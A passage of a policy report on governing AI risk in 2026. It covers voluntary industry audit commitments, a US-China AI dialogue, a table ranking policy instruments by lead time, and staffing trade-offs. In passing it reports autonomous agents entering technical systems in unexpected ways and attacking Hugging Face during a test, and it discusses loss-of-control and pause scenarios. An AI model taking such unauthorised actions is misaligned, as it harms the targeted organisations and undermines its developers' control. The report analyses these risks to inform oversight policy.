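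On 3 December the White House added dates to the commitments. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date. The controls are supposed to keep models from entering technical systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the summer.

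These dates will arrive before Congress could pass a law. It will be easy to see whether the companies have met them but harder to tell whether the audits are any good, because a company could hire a friendly auditor, give it little access and still comply. The Accord may gain some force indirectly, because voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that didn't sign (Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026)). If a victim sued over a break-in, a court might ask why a developer had not done what its competitors had promised.

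The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

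The incident channel could be useful soonest. For days, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but did not know whose agent it was. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, officials there might well have suspected the American government. A quick call from American officials to explain that a test had gone wrong could prevent a dangerous mistake, provided the company running the test had told its own government.

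Limits on development are much further off. Each side would want proof that the other was complying, which would require a way to inspect large data centres without exposing secrets. The rivalry over chips makes agreement harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Such controls may lengthen the American lead and so make it easier for the United States to pause, but they also give China less reason to agree to a pause.

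### Putting the instruments in order

The table is ordered by lead time. All of the work should start now, but the results will arrive at different times. The estimates are rough, and politics could change any of them.

| Instrument | Threat it mainly addresses | When it might help | What is known of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrests and joint investigations** | Misuse | Within months | Police have made arrests, but nobody has measured the effect on break-ins |
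| **Incident reporting** | Both | Within months where a law exists | The EU receives reports but lacks an overall picture |
| **Staged access for defenders** | Misuse | Within weeks of a new model | Early access can lead to repairs; the advantage probably lasts only months |
| **Providers' reports of criminal use** | Misuse | Within months for monitoring, a year or more for new duties | Companies have closed accounts, and attackers have used other models |
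| **Audits and evaluators inside companies** | Unauthorised agent actions, and later loss of control | One to two years | METR and Redwood found real weaknesses at OpenAI |
| **Public evaluators** | Both | One to three years for new staff | The British institute's tests inform defenders; no one knows how much harm they prevent |
| **Safety cases and pause conditions** | Loss of control | One to two years for containment, longer for misaligned systems | One company has paused and made repairs; the harder cases need new research |
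| **International limits on development** | Loss of control | Five years or more | So far there are only statements |

If an agreement takes five years to negotiate and is needed in 2031, talks have to start now. If governments waited until the danger was obvious, they would have only the instruments near the top of the table, most of which do little against a system that people can no longer stop.

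### Whether long-term rules take effort from policing

Security firms are turning away victims of today's crimes and CISA has lost staff, so some people will reasonably object that a government busy with audits and treaties neglects those victims.

Much of the long-term work uses different people and money from police work. Taking diplomats off the dialogue with China would not provide more detectives, and under the Accord the companies hire their own auditors. Some of the long-term work also helps the police, who can use the same incident reports and records of what an agent did.

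The answer is weaker for the few specialists who can reconstruct an agent's actions, since police and evaluators both need them. If an agency has 40 of them and assigns four to evaluating new models, investigations immediately lose a tenth of their experts. If those four also train eight recruits in their first year, investigations could end the year with more experts than before, but some victims would have waited longer. A government should therefore pay for the recruits when it creates the evaluation team, rather than only reassigning existing specialists.

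Legislators' time is also scarce. AP reports that members of Congress still disagree about whether federal rules should override state laws and whether the Senate needs a new committee on AI. Congress could pass the incident-reporting duty separately while it debates these questions. If the duty has to wait for one large bill that settles everything, the police will go without information they could have had next year.
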